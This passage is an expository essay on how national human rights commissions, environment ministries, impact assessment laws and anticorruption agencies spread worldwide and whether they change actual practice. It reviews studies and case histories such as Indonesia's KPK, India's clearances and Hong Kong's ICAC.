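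The corrected scores show average respect for human rights improving since around 1980, whereas the uncorrected scores showed hardly any improvement. The correction also changed the estimated relationship between ratifying the Convention against Torture and a country's human rights record from negative to positive. Fariss later found the same for a larger set of human rights treaties.

This makes it hard to sustain the claim that treaties increase repression, but it doesn't prove that they reduce it, because better-behaved governments may be more willing to ratify. The correction also depends heavily on the event records. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued in 2018 that the upward trend comes from including mass killings, which are rare and have become rarer, and that estimates without them show no improvement in ordinary repression. If governments stopped massacring people but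 tortured as many prisoners as before, the unchanged torture could appear in Fariss's model as stricter monitoring. Both sides agree that the annual reports cover only the part of governments' conduct that monitors knew about.

### The spread of national commissions

A national human rights commission resembles the science councils more than a treaty does, because a government has to found, staff and fund it. Some commissions are ombudsmen who take complaints against public officials, and others mostly advise or do research. France has had one since 1947, but most are much younger. In 1991 representatives of existing commissions met in Paris and agreed on standards called the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram 2017) reports that the UN has promoted commissions since then and that they have spread to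 almost 120 countries.

Some of the UN's methods resembled UNESCO's. In 1995 the UN published a handbook on how to establish and strengthen a commission. From 1995 to 2003 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had a special adviser on the subject, Brian Burdekin, a former human rights commissioner of Australia. Under the Paris Principles, which are not binding, a commission should have a broad mandate set out in law, members from different parts of society, and enough money to be independent of the government.

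An earlier study by Linos and Pegram (2016) examined how closely governments copied the Principles, recording 22 legal safeguards and functions of commissions in 107 countries. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firmly worded parts. Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states ignored the task or did less of it than before. Linos and Pegram concluded that making a task optional may be no better than leaving it out, which makes diplomatic compromises over wording more harmful than people had assumed.

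Human rights commissions are reviewed after they are set up, whereas UNESCO counted a mission as a success once a council existed. In the commissions' global association, now called GANHRI, a committee of commission members grades their peers against the Paris Principles. An A means full compliance and a B partial compliance. Until 2017 there was also a C, for commissions that did not comply. An A gives a commission the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council, so a government that wants its commission heard there has a reason to care about the grade.

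According to Linos and Pegram, the committee downgraded commissions in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela between 2007 and 2015. It also makes exceptions for performance. In 2015 it called the Palestinian commission effective, despite its concern that no law had established the commission. But a grade based largely on laws and documents can leave out a lot about how a commission works in practice. Alkarama, a human rights group that works on the Arab world, complained in 2016 that Qatar's national human rights committee had kept its A although it was not independent of the government. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission kept its A after losing about half of its workforce in 2012.

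### Worse numbers first

*Conditional Decoupling: Assessing the Impact of National Human Rights Institutions* (Cole and Ramirez, 2013) examines what happened to abuses after governments founded these commissions, following countries from 1981 to 2004. Its regression models account for governments choosing whether and when to found a commission. It separately analyzes physical integrity rights, which protect people from torture, murder and arbitrary imprisonment by the state, and civil and political rights, which include voting, free speech and freedom of religion.

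They found that every type of commission they studied improved physical integrity in the long run, but civil and political rights did not improve. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education's account of the study, which covered more than 120 countries, abuse ratings got worse at first and improved only about five years after a commission was founded.

Ramirez explained the early rise by comparing a commission to an employer's new sexual harassment policy. Complaints may go up at first because people know where to report harassment and feel more able to do so, then fall if behaviour changes. A new commission could raise a country's abuse rating in the same way, because victims have an office to visit and foreign monitors can quote it. Cole and Ramirez also suggest that more acts may have come to count as abuses, which is close to Fariss's argument.

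Anyone who judged commissions by their first two or three years of ratings would therefore tend to rank one that took testimony from prisoners below one that did nothing, because the testimony would make its country look worse. Governments could also use this explanation as an excuse, since they can always attribute a rise in reported torture to better reporting. To distinguish better reporting from more torture, an evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on people's willingness to complain, such as prison registers, autopsies or surveys that ask about past years. Without such evidence, the evaluator has to wait to see whether the ratings improve. In Cole and Ramirez's data they did, and if monitors were becoming stricter during those years, the real improvement may have been larger than the improvement in the ratings.

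Indonesia is one of the two countries that Cole and Ramirez examined in more depth. President Suharto, a dictator, created a commission in 1993, just before an international conference on human rights, and put generals on it. Critics said he wanted to make the country look good. According to Ramirez, the members then "began to take their role at least somewhat seriously" and identified prisoners being held without a clear charge or trial. Five years later, abuses had fallen overall.

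The case is good evidence that people appointed for show may start doing the job. It is weaker evidence that the commission reduced abuse, because Suharto fell from power in 1998, five years after he founded it. A change of regime would probably have affected the police and the army far more than a small commission could. The statistical models can separate the commission's effect from that of political change better than a single case can, but only as far as they measure political change accurately.

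Argentina, the other country, shows that improvement can also reverse. After a change of government, it set up a commission to investigate past abuses. But during the economic downturn of the 1990s, the state returned to excessive force, torture and arbitrary detention. New human rights reforms began after Néstor Kirchner became president in 2003, and reports of abuse again rose before they fell. Most of that decline must have come after 2004, when the study's data end, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't add to the statistical evidence.

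Ramirez explains the difference between the two groups of rights by where international pressure has concentrated. Nearly every government agrees that torture and unlawful killing are wrong, so pressure has focused on them, while many governments do not accept Western standards on speech and elections. Downs and colleagues would probably point to how much each reform threatens a ruler's hold on power. A ruler can often reduce torture in police stations and stay in office, but may not survive a free election. The study's evidence does not show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the same office with the same staff can change one kind of conduct and have no effect on another.

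These results look more favourable than the findings on treaties, but the 2007 study of treaties tested for delayed effects only in states that had been repressive when they ratified, while Cole and Ramirez averaged over a much wider range of states. Commissions might also achieve more because they have people in the country who can visit prisons, whereas a treaty committee meets in Geneva and reads what governments send it.

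### Which commissions do their job

Cole and Ramirez found benefits from all types of commission, but some commissions may still work better than others. Linos and Pegram used statistics and case studies to examine what makes a commission effective. They found that formal safeguards in its founding law contribute greatly to its effectiveness, even in authoritarian states and countries in transition. This is somewhat surprising, because Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that a legal guarantee copied from an international model would have little to do with the office's daily work, particularly under a dictator.

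The power to handle individual complaints was especially useful because it helps a commission build broad support. A report on civil liberties may interest only a few lawyers and journalists, but someone who recovers a pension with the office's help will tell other people about it. A government that later wants to close the office has to deal with these supporters. However, the Paris Principles, the UN's model for such commissions, made this power optional, and Linos and Pegram's earlier results suggest that authoritarian governments tend to neglect optional tasks.

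Peru's ombudsman is one of their cases, and it worked under a government that did not much want scrutiny. President Alberto Fujimori had closed Congress in 1992. His 1993 constitution provided for an independent ombudsman, and a 1995 law set out the office's powers. The office opened in 1996 under Jorge Santistevan, a lawyer. Electing or removing the ombudsman required a two-thirds vote of Congress, so a simple majority loyal to the president could not remove him. The office took complaints from the public, investigated forced sterilisations in the government's family planning programme, and helped secure pardons for hundreds of people wrongly convicted of terrorism.

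In 1997 Fujimori's supporters in Congress dismissed three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal who had opposed a third term for him, but the ombudsman's office survived and went on to criticise the conduct of the 2000 election. Legal safeguards and the choice of Santistevan as ombudsman probably both helped, though a single case cannot show how much each contributed. Governments that write strong safeguards may also be more tolerant to begin with, but that is a less convincing explanation of Peru in the 1990s.

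Sri Lanka shows how a commission can become ineffective while its law stays the same. Its commission dates from 1997 and at first had an A rating. The constitution required the president to appoint members recommended by a separate Constitutional Council, but by 2006 the council had lapsed, and President Mahinda Rajapaksa appointed the members directly. That year the commission stopped work on about 2,000 complaints about disappearances. The civil war was intensifying and people were disappearing again, so these were the kind of cases for which the country most needed a commission. The commission still had offices, staff and a legal mandate, so a researcher counting the countries with a commission would have included Sri Lanka throughout.

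GANHRI's predecessor downgraded Sri Lanka's commission from an A to a B in 2007. The downgrade did not restore the commission's independence, and the war ended in 2009 with very large numbers of civilian deaths. In 2015 a new government amended the constitution to limit the president's control over appointments, and new members took office. The commission regained its A in 2018. Its foreign sponsors had identified the problem within about a year, but it was not fixed until Sri Lankan voters changed the government.

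## Environment ministries and impact assessment laws

Researchers can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, while figures on torture depend on what victims report and how hard monitors look. This makes it easier to tell whether environmental institutions change anything after governments adopt them. Environment ministries were rare in 1970, and by 2017, 176 countries had environmental framework laws, according to IISD's *Environmental Laws Impeded by Lack of Enforcement* (2019).

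Many countries also have an environmental impact assessment law, which requires anyone who wants to build a dam, mine or motorway to study the likely damage before the government decides whether to allow it. The developer must usually publish the study and take public comments. The government can generally still approve a harmful project once it has considered the study. The United States passed the first such law in 1969, and dozens of countries copied it over the next few decades.

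*The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century* (Frank, Hironaka and Schofer, 2000) set out to explain the spread of environment ministries and impact assessment laws, along with national parks, local chapters of international environmental associations, and membership of intergovernmental environmental organisations. Using world society theory, it proposed that the idea of a proper state had changed to include protecting nature, and that governments followed. The usual explanation had been domestic: pollution gets worse, people get rich enough to care, and the government acts.

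They used event-history analysis, as Jang had for science ministries. If the domestic explanation is right, a country's chance of adopting an institution should rise with environmental damage and national wealth. If their global explanation is right, it should rise as the principle becomes established worldwide. It should rise most in countries with many ties to international organisations and many "receptor sites", such as scientific institutes that can pick up ideas from abroad and pass them on to officials. The global explanation did better for all five measures, even when they controlled for damage and wealth.

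The result on ties is more convincing than the one on worldwide acceptance of the principle. Acceptance grows year by year, but so do many other things that could lead governments to found ministries, and their effects are hard to separate. Ties are less affected by this problem because they differ between countries in the same year. But a country with many ties probably also has more contact with aid donors, so the result does not show that its government copied the model because it seemed proper.

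### What moves a government to adopt

In *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) asked why countries respond to the same international conditions at different times. They tracked the founding of environmental ministries from 1960 to 2009 and considered three outside influences: pressure from foreign governments, help with building capacity, and learning from others. Countries had strong incentives to create a ministry when they were becoming democracies while environmental problems were prominent internationally. They concluded that democratisation opens a country to international influence.

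This is plausible, since a new democratic government is often reorganising its ministries anyway and wants to be on good terms with foreign governments. But we can infer little from it about what happens next, because the new government may have voters who want cleaner rivers, or it may mainly want aid. Donors may even prefer weak ministries. AidData's *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid* suggests that they may direct environmental aid to countries with little capacity, to help build it up, rather than to governments that have already shown commitment.

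In Japan, international and domestic pressure came within two months of each other. Buichi Oishi, the head of the Environment Agency, was going to tell the United Nations conference in Stockholm in June 1972 that Japan would use impact assessment in planning public works. According to an account published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the cabinet agreed to a measure on 6 June to back up his speech. Air pollution from the petrochemical complex at Yokkaichi had made residents ill, and on 24 July a court found the companies negligent because they had chosen the site without first studying the effects.

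Even so, an impact assessment bill died in parliament in 1983 after industry opposed it, and Japan did not pass its *Environmental Impact Assessment Act* until 1997. From 1984, agencies carried out assessments under a cabinet decision. A researcher who counted laws would have recorded nothing in Japan for those years, although developers were already writing assessments. The long opposition also suggests that Japanese companies expected the government to enforce the law and expected it to burden them.

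### From ministries to emissions

Frederick Buttel, an American environmental sociologist, objected in a comment published alongside the 2000 paper that its five measures recorded symbols of environmental concern and did not show whether anyone was protecting the environment. A government can designate a park and still allow logging in it. The data on ministries are open to the same objection. In QoG's *Environmental ministry establishment*, a data series from the University of Gothenburg, a country gets a 1 in the year it founds a ministry and a 0 in every other year. The series therefore does not distinguish a ministry with thousands of inspectors from one with only a minister and a secretary.

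In their reply, Frank and his colleagues argued that environmental protection had become a global institution, and that such institutions have consequences even when policy and practice are only loosely linked. Their data could not settle this, because all five measures recorded adoption rather than practice.

In *The Effects of World Society on Environmental Protection Outcomes* (2005), Evan Schofer and Ann Hironaka studied emissions over time instead of parks and ministries. They looked at chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and carbon dioxide. Emissions of both gases were lower as the international environmental regime grew, after controlling for other influences.

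They also gave three conditions under which an international institution should affect outcomes. First, it is highly structured, with definite rules and organisations rather than general declarations. The ozone regime became more structured in a few years. The 1985 Vienna Convention required no cuts, the 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and a 1990 amendment required them to stop. Second, the institution reaches many levels of society, so that a chemical company hears the same demand from its regulator, its customers and its own engineers. Third, it persists. A ministry that survives for twenty years trains people and gathers data, and companies stop expecting it to go away. The delay that Cole and Ramirez found with human rights commissions fits this third condition.

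CFCs had substitutes that a few large companies could make, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the ozone regime's success is partly due to enforcement and cheap alternatives. Carbon dioxide is a harder test because it comes from nearly everything an economy does. The results are also harder to interpret, because the environmental regime grew over the same decades in which rich countries moved from manufacturing to services and imported more of their goods. If a steel mill moved abroad, the country it left would appear to have reduced its emissions, even though they had only moved with the mill.

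"Lower" also means lower than emissions would otherwise have been. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Bega, 2026) reported that global greenhouse gas emissions rose 2.3 percent in 2024, to 57.7 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent. That growth rate is more than four times the yearly average of the 2010s. Forty years of ministries, laws and treaties may have slowed the growth, but they have not stopped it. On climate change, the regime as a whole has so far been a case of means-ends decoupling, even if it had an effect.

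### How weak pressures could add up

Case studies of particular laws and agencies tend to reach more pessimistic conclusions than Schofer and Hironaka's statistical analysis. Hironaka's *Greening the Globe* (2014) accepts much of this pessimism, citing research that finds treaties often fail to improve practice, environmental agencies often don't fulfil their mandates, and social movements rarely influence outcomes. Hironaka attributes the contrast to researchers looking for a "smoking gun", a single policy that leads directly to a result. She thinks change comes more from the combined effect of many small influences, as a swarm of bees can kill although each sting is minor.

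Pressure to protect the environment comes from laws and ministries, but also from scientists, journalists, consumers, product standards and green parties. International institutions put a problem on the agenda, give people jobs working on it and spread the idea that it matters. Those people then press for broadly similar changes in many places, though the institutions themselves rarely force anyone to act. The pressures can also strengthen each other, for example when an advocacy group can cite a law.

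Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's emissions would grow by 3 percent a year if nobody did anything, and that ten separate pressures each reduce that growth by 0.2 percentage points. Emissions then grow by 1 percent a year. After twenty years they are up 22 percent instead of 81 percent, which is a large effect. But if researchers study the pressures one at a time and can only detect effects of 0.5 points or more, all ten studies will find no effect. Environmentalists will also be disappointed, since emissions are still rising.

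Some research supports parts of this account. Longhofer and Schofer studied how the global regime helps create environmental associations inside countries. Evans, Schofer and Hironaka (2020) found that countries with strong ties to international organisations have more environmental protests covered by international media, and that this effect is stronger in less democratic countries. However, they counted only protests that received coverage, and foreign journalists may hear about more protests where local activists have contacts abroad. Fariss raised the same difficulty about reports of torture.

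Hironaka's account is hard to test because it can accommodate most contrary evidence. If a law fails, she can answer that no single law had to work. She writes that it is "usually impossible to enumerate and measure all of the possible mechanisms", so a critic cannot show that all of them were present and had no effect. Timing doesn't help much either, because the CFC cuts that came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified fit two explanations. Downs and colleagues took them as a sign that the protocol required little. Hironaka expects practice to change before policy in some cases, since both respond to the same broad pressures.

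Researchers could still find evidence against the theory. They can test the pressures together, which is roughly what Schofer and Hironaka did, and compare countries that gained many international ties with similar countries that gained few. If the first group did no better after a number of years set in advance, that would count heavily against the theory. Without a set period, supporters could always say that it is too early to judge. Researchers could also compare pollutants that attract a lot of international attention with others that cost about as much to control but attract little. If both fell equally, technology or wealth would be a better explanation than the combined international pressures.

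*Outcomes of global environmentalism* (Shorette 2012) partly supports the theory, in a test it could have failed. Countries more integrated into world culture used less chemical fertiliser and pesticide overall, but the effect varied with a country's position in the world economy. The theory has passed some tests of the direction of effects, but it does not predict their size or timing.

### Enforcement, as far as UNEP can see it

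The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the broadest assessments of how governments apply environmental law. Its first, in 2019, concluded that weak enforcement was a global trend. Its latest global survey, *Environmental Rule of Law* (2023), again found that countries had adopted many laws but that implementation lagged behind. UNEP's more recent *No Transition Without Justice* (2026) is based on a literature review and 14 case studies rather than a global survey.

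To track this with data, UNEP collected answers to a set of questions about each country. Many of the questions are about whether the law gives people a right to environmental information, whether the country has specialised prosecutors, or whether people can sue over environmental harm they haven't suffered themselves. The answers are useful, but they mostly cover what governments have adopted. Buttel's objection therefore applies to this survey too, even though its subject is the gap between law and practice. UNEP's first recommendation was to standardise and track better indicators.

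Figures on outcomes also need careful interpretation. UNEP reported that 99 percent of people live where the air does not meet World Health Organization (WHO) standards. But the WHO had halved its guideline for fine particles in 2021, which put almost everyone above it, so the figure provides little evidence of whether enforcement got better or worse. Figures on commitments have a similar problem. In October 2026, Nitnaware reported in *Only a quarter of global ecosystem restoration commitments implemented, UN report finds* that countries had carried out 25 percent of their commitments to restore ecosystems, which measures the gap between commitments and implementation but not the effect of the commitments.

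Better evidence comes from the pandemic, when at least 46 countries relaxed environmental requirements, according to UNEP, and some suspended the duty to comply. Governments usually said they wanted to ease the burden on industry. A rule burdens industry only if some companies follow it, so the requests for relief suggest that at least some had been complying.

In March 2020, the United States Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would generally not penalise companies if the pandemic caused them to miss routine monitoring and reporting. The economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson found that air pollution then rose by about 12 percent in counties with many industrial sites that release toxic chemicals, relative to counties with few. One agency's enforcement seems to have mattered a lot by itself here. But the United States has one of the older and better-staffed environmental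 agencies, and relaxing the rules in a country that never had inspectors would probably change much less.

### Impact assessment in India

India made impact assessment compulsory for many kinds of project in 1994 and replaced the rules in 2006. The developer first submits a form describing the project and the land around it, and an expert committee decides what the assessment must cover. The developer hires a consultant to write a draft, and the state pollution control board usually holds a public hearing near the site. The developer must address the objections in the final version. The committee reviews it and recommends a decision, and the environment ministry, or a state authority for smaller projects, grants or refuses clearance. Clearance comes with conditions, and the developer must report on them every six months. The government can cancel a clearance if the developer deliberately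 hid or falsified information.

The consultant who prepares an impact assessment works for the developer, who wants a clearance, so the consultant has a reason to find little damage. Some consultants barely study the site. ELAW's *EIA Procedure*, which compares national rules, includes one under which consultants can lose their registration for submitting plagiarised reports. A 2016 review of 216 projects by India's government auditor found that a quarter of the assessments did not cover what the committee had asked for. The ministry had not penalised anyone in two years for breaking the conditions of a clearance.

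Some developers skip the assessment and start building. In 2017 India's environment ministry gave them six months to apply for clearance for projects they had already started. This largely defeats the purpose, because an assessment can't protect a forest that the developer has already cut down. The Supreme Court ruled in May 2025 that such clearances were illegal, then withdrew the ruling in November.

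These practices make the Indian law look like a clear case of policy-practice decoupling, but even a poor assessment puts the developer's specific claims in a public document, where people can check them. Since 2010 people have also been able to challenge a clearance before the National Green Tribunal, a specialised environmental court, and then appeal to the Supreme Court.

Opponents of a new airport at Mopa, in the Indian state of Goa, challenged its environmental clearance in court. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the assessment had ignored significant information and that the developer had not accurately reported or addressed concerns from the public consultation. The judges compared the application form with other records and saw that it left out forests and ecologically sensitive areas near the site. They suspended the clearance and sent the project back to the expert committee,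 which recommended it again within weeks, with more conditions. The court lifted the suspension in January 2020 and appointed a public research institute to oversee compliance. Flights began in 2023 from the site the government had wanted.

In 2005, the South Korean company POSCO signed an agreement to build a steel plant in the Indian state of Odisha that would eventually produce 12 million tonnes a year. The environmental impact assessment covered only a first phase of 4 million tonnes, so nobody had studied the effects of the full plant. An activist, Prafulla Samantara, challenged the plant's environmental clearance at the National Green Tribunal, which suspended it in 2012 and told the environment ministry to review it. The ministry renewed the clearance in 2014.

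POSCO gave up the site in 2017. By then villagers had been resisting the loss of their land for twelve years, the company had failed to secure the iron ore it wanted, and the steel market had weakened. The tribunal's ruling, which rested on a document the company had to submit, had also added nearly two years of delay to a project already in trouble. An evaluator looking for one decisive cause would probably choose the ore or the villagers and give the assessment law no credit, despite this delay.

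## Anticorruption agencies

Unlike an environment ministry, which mostly regulates companies, an anticorruption agency may have to arrest the ministers who fund it. Even so, the number of these agencies grew from 12 in 1990 to 41 in 2000 and 98 in 2008, according to *Contextual Choices in Fighting Corruption* (Mungiu-Pippidi, Loncaric and colleagues, 2011). Many followed the model of a commission that Hong Kong, then a British colony, opened in 1974.

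### What Hong Kong's commission had behind it

In 1973 Peter Godber, a senior police officer in Hong Kong, fled to Britain while under investigation for unexplained wealth. His escape set off public protests. The police had been responsible for investigating corruption, but the governor, Murray MacLehose, gave that work to a new Independent Commission Against Corruption, which answered directly to him. One department investigated corruption, a second advised public bodies on how to prevent it, and a third educated the public. Britain sent Godber back in 1975, and a Hong Kong court jailed him for four years.

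Any government can set up three departments, but Doig, Watt and Williams (2005), in *Measuring 'success' in five African Anti-Corruption Commissions*, point to conditions in Hong Kong that were much harder to copy. The government badly wanted to reassure investors and could give its agencies draconian powers. For instance, an official who lived beyond his salary had to explain the money in court or face conviction. Corruption was concentrated in the police, so the commission knew where to start. The commission had plenty of money and could recruit senior people from outside the colony, and judges were willing to convict police officers.

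The commission still nearly failed. In October 1977 policemen broke into its offices, and Governor MacLehose had to announce a partial amnesty for offences committed before that year. It survived largely because he kept supporting it. A commission whose targets include the head of government can't count on such support.

### Exporting the model

According to GI-ACE, a British-funded research programme on corruption, the World Bank and other development agencies vigorously promoted anticorruption agencies in Africa in the 1990s and early 2000s. Doig and colleagues explain that an anticorruption agency appealed to donors because it let them bypass the national police, gave them a single organisation to fund, and was a visible sign that a government was committed to reform.

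The UN Convention against Corruption, which came into force in 2005, turned this advice into a treaty obligation, and 125 countries had ratified it by 2008. Members must have one or more bodies to prevent corruption, and bodies or people who specialise in enforcing the law against it. They can meet these duties without founding a new agency, but a new agency is easy to show to a reviewer. The convention also calls for independence and adequate resources, but it could not provide these or ensure that judges were honest.

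Foreign promotion may not explain which countries adopted agencies, though. *Anticorruption Agencies in Democracies* (Chrun, 2019) follows 91 democracies from 1987 to 2016, 60 of which founded an agency in that period. Countries where experts perceived more corruption were more likely to found one, and a free press also seemed to make it more likely. Membership of international organisations made no detectable difference. World society theory predicts the opposite on both corruption and membership. But Chrun's model lets the general likelihood of adoption change from year to year, which largely removes the effect of any influence that reached every country at once, and the sample excludes autocracies. Chrun thinks foreign influence came later, because governments gave their agencies stronger powers where more international NGOs were active.

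### Five agencies in Africa, and how donors judged them

Doig and colleagues visited Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia in 2004. They wrote that donors had "carpet-bombed" Africa with the Hong Kong model, whatever the local conditions. Most of the agencies were doing some work, but little of it ended in court. Malawi's agency had 78 staff and, according to its latest annual report at the time, had concluded 118 of more than 1,600 cases awaiting investigation. Zambia's received 5,840 reports from 1997 to 2001 and won 91 convictions. Tanzania's had 714 employees, more than most of its counterparts, and in one year closed 1,041 cases without prosecution and won 14 convictions.

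These figures don't show how many of the complaints had merit. Most of the 12,000 that one Ghanaian agency received in a year were about family matters. But Doig and colleagues found political obstruction in all five countries. An agency usually needed the attorney-general's consent to prosecute, and the attorney-general was usually a political appointee. Governments were also often more willing to expose their predecessors' corruption than their own. Zambia's government under President Frederick Chiluba had at one point wanted to abolish its agency, and his successor then set up a donor-funded task force to investigate him.

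Donors paid for a lot of this work, except in Ghana, but they tended to fund investigations and campaigns and neglect administration. In 2001 donor support for Zambia's agency was three times the agency's own budget, yet the agency reported that it had been unable to afford a finance department, and one donor complained about its financial reports.

The donors judged success poorly. Denmark's aid agency rated Uganda's Inspectorate of Government satisfactory although the Inspectorate had almost entirely missed its main target, high-profile cases. Britain's aid agency measured its support in Uganda only by whether officials delivered a strategy and a coordinating forum did its work. In Ghana, reviewers counted outputs such as the number of teachers who had attended training. Many donor staff did not know what their own offices had tried before, and the records were missing, whereas UNESCO had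 known whether its science councils existed.

Uganda's Leadership Code shows what could happen when donors did choose a demanding target. The code required 17,000 officials and politicians to declare their assets every two years, on a form that consultants had expanded from 2 pages to 19. The 23 inspectorate staff working on it could check about 140 forms a year. At that rate, one round would take about 120 years (Doig and colleagues say 12, which seems to be a slip). When a presidential adviser refused to declare his assets, the World Bank made compliance a condition of a $150 million loan. The president removed him but gave him a letter confirming that he would later get a job again.

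Doig and colleagues concluded that none of the agencies had measurably reduced corruption. They put much of the blame on donors for expecting poorly equipped investigators to catch top politicians, which the donors' own countries seldom manage. They recommended a "good enough" agency that does fewer things well and wins enough cases to earn public trust without provoking politicians into crippling it. That is sensible advice for an agency's survival, but a corrupt government may have wanted an agency that leaves ministers alone.

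### Do countries with an agency control corruption better?

Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in a study for Norway's aid agency. They compared countries that had an anticorruption agency in 2008 with countries that did not, using corruption ratings from Transparency International, the World Bank and a commercial firm that produces them for investors. Each comparison covered 130 to 189 countries and was run with and without a control for human development, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. They also tracked the commercial firm's average rating from five years before an agency opened to five years after.

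Having an agency made no statistically significant difference in any of these tests. Neither did having an ombudsman or ratifying the UN convention, though the convention was only about three years old at the time. Freedom of information laws did slightly better, but the association was small. After controlling for development, each extra year with such a law was associated with a score 0.016 points better on Transparency International's ten-point index, or about a sixth of a point over a decade.

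These results are less conclusive than Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues suggest in calling them extremely robust. The published table marks the results for agencies as not significant without giving their size, so a reader can't tell a precise estimate near zero from an imprecise one. Another problem is that, according to Chrun, more corrupt democracies are more likely to found an agency. Of the ten countries that Transparency International rated least corrupt in 2018, only Singapore had one. If agencies reduced corruption in these more corrupt countries to the average level, comparing countries with and without agencies in a single year would show no difference.

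The before-and-after test avoids that problem, but five years is short, since Cole and Ramirez found that human rights commissions took about that long to show any benefit. The ratings are also largely expert opinion, and experts may well rate a country worse after its ministers go on trial.

Still, nothing in the data suggests that the typical agency brings a large benefit, and Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues have a plausible explanation. In many countries officials routinely favour relatives and allies, and the people who would have to empower an agency profit from this. An agency works only if rulers already respect independent courts, and countries with such rulers have little need for one. Transparency International's *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* reports little evidence of a clear overall link, but finds that agencies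 in several countries seem to have had a significant effect under certain conditions.

Even a forceful agency can fail to reduce corruption. Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate gained real power under pressure from the European Union, as Chrun describes. By 2015 the country had jailed 18 ministers in three years. Yet Mungiu-Pippidi (2015) reports in *Corruption Control by State-Society Designs* that 65 percent of public contracts were still corrupt, the same share as in 2007. If that estimate is right, Romania is a case of means-ends decoupling, because prosecutors did their job but officials kept awarding contracts as before.

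### Indonesia's commission, before and after 2019

Indonesia founded its Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) in 2002, four years after Suharto fell. The KPK had several of the supports that Hong Kong's commission had. It could tap phones without a judge's permission and prosecute its own cases, and the law that created it also created a special court to hear them. It has investigated more than 1,500 cases, according to ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore. In 2018 the court sentenced Setya Novanto, a former speaker of the House, to 15 years in prison for his part in a fraud over electronic identity cards.

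Indonesia's KPK did not lose a case for about 15 years. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Indonesian Anticorruption Institutions at Risk, Part 2* describes what was probably its first defeat, when the Supreme Court acquitted a former official in 2019. The KPK won so consistently partly because it could not drop a case after opening a full investigation, which gave it a strong reason to pick cases it could win. Over the same years, Indonesia rose from 122nd to 89th in Transparency International's ranking. Other reforms probably contributed, and the number of countries in the ranking changed, so the rise is only weak evidence that the KPK reduced corruption.

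The KPK had no governor to protect it, but it was very popular. When police arrested two of its commissioners in 2009, public anger helped get them released. Politicians who wanted to restrain it argued that it should concentrate on prevention instead of catching people in the act. On 17 September 2019, parliament passed a law that put the KPK under the executive branch, made its staff civil servants, and created a supervisory board whose permission it needed for wiretaps and searches. A week later, students protested in Jakarta and other cities, and police used tear gas on the crowd around parliament (RSIS 2019), but the law stayed in force.

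In 2021 the KPK dismissed more than 50 employees, including experienced investigators, after they failed a civics test for their new civil service status. That year the Constitutional Court removed the need for the board's permission but upheld most of the law. Transparency International Indonesia rated the KPK's independence at 83 percent in 2019, but the score had fallen sharply by 2023 (Saptohutomo, 2023, *KPK's independence, integrity and performance plummet after 2019 KPK Law revisions*).

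Verfassungsblog's *Reinstating Corruption* (2020) overstated the amendment's effect when it said, a year later, that the KPK could no longer effectively investigate and prosecute. The KPK still arrested two sitting ministers before the end of 2020. But some politically awkward cases stalled. ICW and PSHK's *Corruption Eradication Commission Performance Evaluation Report for the 2019-2024 Period* mentions Harun Masiku, a ruling party candidate suspected of paying a bribe, who was still at large although the official who took the money had gone to prison.

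### Tamed or empty from the start

A weakened agency may look much like one that never worked. Both may have an office, a legal mandate and few cases against powerful people. But politicians have no reason to rewrite the law to restrain an agency that does nothing, so the 2019 law is evidence that the KPK had been effective, at least at prosecuting politicians.

In 2015 Moldova's prime minister dismissed the head of the national anticorruption centre soon after the centre arrested a party leader who was himself a former prime minister. Mungiu-Pippidi and Dadašov (2016) call such dismissals common, especially where agency heads take their job seriously. In 2009 South Africa disbanded its Directorate of Special Operations, an elite investigative unit that had pursued Jacob Zuma, who became president that year.

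Downs and colleagues' argument fits these cases best, since an agency can be easy for a government to found and start to harm its interests only once the investigators are good. Meyer and Rowan's theory does not explain them well, because in Indonesia the agency's daily work matched its formal mandate, and politicians then changed the mandate.

Agencies with different histories also need different kinds of help. Training and computers may be useful to an agency that has never had competent investigators. The KPK had them and then dismissed some of the best, so it lacked political protection. A researcher can usually tell the two histories apart from yearly records of who the agency charged, and from whether its powers were cut before or after it charged anyone important.

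### How aid can reward appearance

A harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous species gets some of the protection without the poison. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) applies this idea, called isomorphic mimicry, to governments that receive aid. In the Solomon Islands, for example, a foreign mission helped provide a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited and magistrates rarely visited.

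Like Meyer and Rowan, they hold that an organisation can earn support through approved structures as well as through good work. They add that its choice depends on what its funders can see and reward. Donors can most easily report training sessions, money spent and reforms enacted. If an agency's director gets the same grant whether or not she prosecutes a minister, prosecuting him brings her only risk, so running workshops is safer for her career. Her investigators learn to follow procedure and avoid initiative. The agency can therefore become a sham even if nobody planned it that way.

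Donors can make this worse by asking a new organisation to do too much too soon, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. Uganda's 17,000 asset declarations are an example. When such a task fails, the usual responses are a better policy, more training, more money or a separate project that the donor runs. These are all reasonable, but they let everyone avoid asking whether the organisation has any reason to perform.

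To show how little government capability had improved, they calculated how long weak states would need to catch up with Singapore. On one scale, where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar had reached 2.5 after 60 years of independence. That is a gain of 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that rate the remaining 7.5 points would take another 300 years. The average for the 15 weakest countries, across three such scales, was 672 years. These estimates assume that progress continues at the same rate, which it may not. They also don't show that mimicry caused the slow progress, since civil war and poverty could have had the same effect.

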